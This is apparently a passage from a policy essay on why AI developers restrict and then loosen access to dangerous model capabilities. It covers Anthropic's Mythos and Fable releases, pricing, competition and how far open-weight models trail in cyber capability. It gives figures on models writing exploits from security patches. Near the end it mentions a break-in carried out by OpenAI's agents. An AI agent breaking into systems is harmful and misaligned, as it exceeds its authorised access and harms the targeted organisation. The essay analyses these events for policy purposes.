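Restrictions on particular skills seem to last longer than restrictions on a whole model, mainly because they cost the developer less. Anthropic can sell Fable 5 to almost everyone, and most customers rarely run into its safeguards. Those who do can often apply for an exemption. Restricting the whole model gives every potential customer a reason to complain.

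Some restrictions on capabilities end quickly. Claude Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on how well it could help with AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company walked the policy back a day after the launch. Anthropic kept the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, although they also frustrated legitimate users. It tells users when those safeguards send a request to another model, and the harm they are meant to prevent is easier to explain.

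Restrictions on skills can also loosen gradually. Anthropic has let more organizations use Mythos-class skills over time. It adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer could continue this way until almost nothing was restricted, and outsiders would have no single decision to object to.

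### Rival releases

Competition is the most common pressure in these cases. *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) noted that by the time OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waitlist, Midjourney had been in open beta since mid-July and anyone could download Stable Diffusion. GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on several tests before Anthropic opened Fable 5. Google was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic when it released Argon after months of delays and a leadership shake-up at DeepMind, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

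Developers sometimes keep a restriction after a rival releases a similar model. OpenAI kept to its release schedule for GPT-2 even though other developers had published larger models. It also continued to restrict voice cloning while many other companies sold it. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and voice cloning would have been a minor part of its business. Competition probably matters most when the restricted model is the product a company most wants to sell.

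### Revenue and the stock-market listing

Anthropic had strong financial reasons to release Fable 5. It was subsidizing its Glasswing partners' use of Mythos Preview, whereas a public model would bring in money. It had also recently filed for a stock-market listing, and prospective investors would want to see that it could sell its best technology.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. It finds the decision understandable and points to an "economic imperative". Everyone at Anthropic could still have been sincere. When a company is unsure whether its safeguards are good enough, a financial incentive can affect how much evidence it asks for.

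The listing also gave Anthropic a reason for caution, because a major attack using Fable 5 could have ruined the share sale. There is no public evidence that the filing changed the release date, though the timing is suggestive.

### Customers and cost

Customers have affected the terms of access more clearly than the dates. Anthropic's September release adjusted the safeguards, cut costs for some users and added privacy protections for businesses. Axios suggested that this could become the new standard approach, with developers having to deal with customers' complaints as well as offer a more intelligent model. OpenAI said it used its 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 Sol partly to find out whether legitimate users could still do their normal work reliably.

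Anthropic also cut the price of its restricted models twice in 2026. The last column of the table shows the cost of a hypothetical job that uses 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

| Restricted model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| Mythos 5, June | $10 | $50 | $150 |
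| Mythos 5.2, by December | $8 | $40 | $120 |

The total price reduction is 68 percent, so a vetted company could buy about three times as many tokens for the same money. Fable 5 cost the same as Mythos 5 at launch, so Anthropic didn't charge vetted users extra for having fewer safeguards.

Competitors' models were cheaper still. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Argon started at $2 and $10, and both prices were due to double after November 30. These prices aren't directly comparable, because models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. But OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. A vetted defender with a limited budget might reasonably have chosen a public model.

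### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Two days after Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview, TechCrunch's *Is Anthropic limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet* (2026) asked whether the company was protecting itself instead. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors Anthropic was short of computing power, though OpenAI is a direct competitor. Gizmodo thought computing limits probably mattered at least as much as safety.

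The launch of Fable 5 gives this theory some support. Anthropic included the model in its subscriptions only through June 22. It planned to charge subscribers separately after that, until it had enough capacity to make Fable 5 a standard part of their plans. If Anthropic was short of capacity in June, it may well have been short in April too, when it charged two and a half times as much.

Anthropic managed the June shortage by charging for usage and limiting what subscriptions included, and it could have done the same in April. A company that only needed to reduce demand could also have used a waitlist, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. It would not have needed to choose defenders of critical software and pay for much of their usage.

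The capacity theory explains the second clock even less well. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, answering a question about exploits shouldn't take much more computing power than answering an equally long question about tax law. Yet Anthropic still restricts answers about exploits while selling answers about tax law to anyone. Scarce capacity may have influenced the date and price of the public release, but safety explains much better which users and skills Anthropic chose.

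### Or was it publicity?

The other skeptical explanation is that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. Such claims do attract attention. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

There was more evidence of danger from Mythos Preview than from GPT-2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing models in 2023. The institute wasn't selling either model. Anthropic may have welcomed the attention, and outsiders can't rule out that this influenced its decision to restrict access, but it did not invent the danger.

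### How far open models trail

A restriction protects much less once anyone can download an equally capable model. Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar test results and comparing the release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and AISI has published its own for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

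| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

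Open models look better on public benchmarks, perhaps because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. Results that a developer selects need even more caution. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot published 35 benchmark results when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, and that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. The announcement came only 37 days after Fable 5's release, but this doesn't mean the overall lag was 37 days.

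The lag also depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched the four-months-older Opus 4.6 on individual hacking tasks. On a simulated attack on a whole network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will make the kind of jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 recently made.

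Open models can also make attacks much cheaper. A 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

If open models trailed Mythos Preview by the usual four to seven months, one would match it between early August and early November 2026. By late October, one had at least partly done so. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release.

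In April, the ability to turn a published fix into an exploit was one reason to worry about Mythos Preview. Within 205 days, while Anthropic was still restricting this ability, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had it in at least some cases. Finding a flaw that nobody has fixed yet is harder, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up completely with Mythos Preview.

### The adaptation buffer

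In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that society should treat the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it. The first model to reach a given level of ability may be extremely expensive, but matching it gets cheaper every year. A government might be able to track the few companies that can build the best model, but to permanently stop a given ability from spreading, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which would be oppressive and ineffective.

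*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that controlling who has a capability blocks beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as more developers appear. It recommends also reducing the harm that a capability causes once it has spread.

Toner describes how to lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or forecasting it earlier. Suppose tests in January show that models will soon be able to carry out a certain attack. A closed model can do it in March and an open one in October, so the buffer is nine months, counting from January. Restricting the closed model until May doesn't lengthen the buffer unless it also slows down the open model, perhaps by making the closed model's answers harder to copy. Otherwise, the restriction mainly keeps attackers from using the closed model for those two months while selected defenders can.

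Anthropic's 63-day restriction was only part of the buffer. The April warning may have been as valuable, because banks and software companies could act on it even if they never got access to Mythos Preview.

### Was the time used?

Defenders made much more progress in finding flaws than in fixing them during this time. Almost seven months after the Mythos announcement, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch. Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that even quick patching may not be enough.

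Toner suggests a broader effort than patching, including training for the companies that run critical infrastructure, better defensive tools and plans for recovering from a major attack. Some of this work, such as a hospital practicing how to restore its records from backups, doesn't require access to a restricted model like Mythos.

Open models can also help defenders once the buffer ends. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Patching has been slow since April, which supports Papadatos's view.

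Toner applies the idea of a buffer only to misuse by people, not to models that escape human control, and acknowledges that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly. It may already be too short for biology. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. The preparations Toner lists include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment. Some of these take years, so governments need to start before a developer announces a restricted model.
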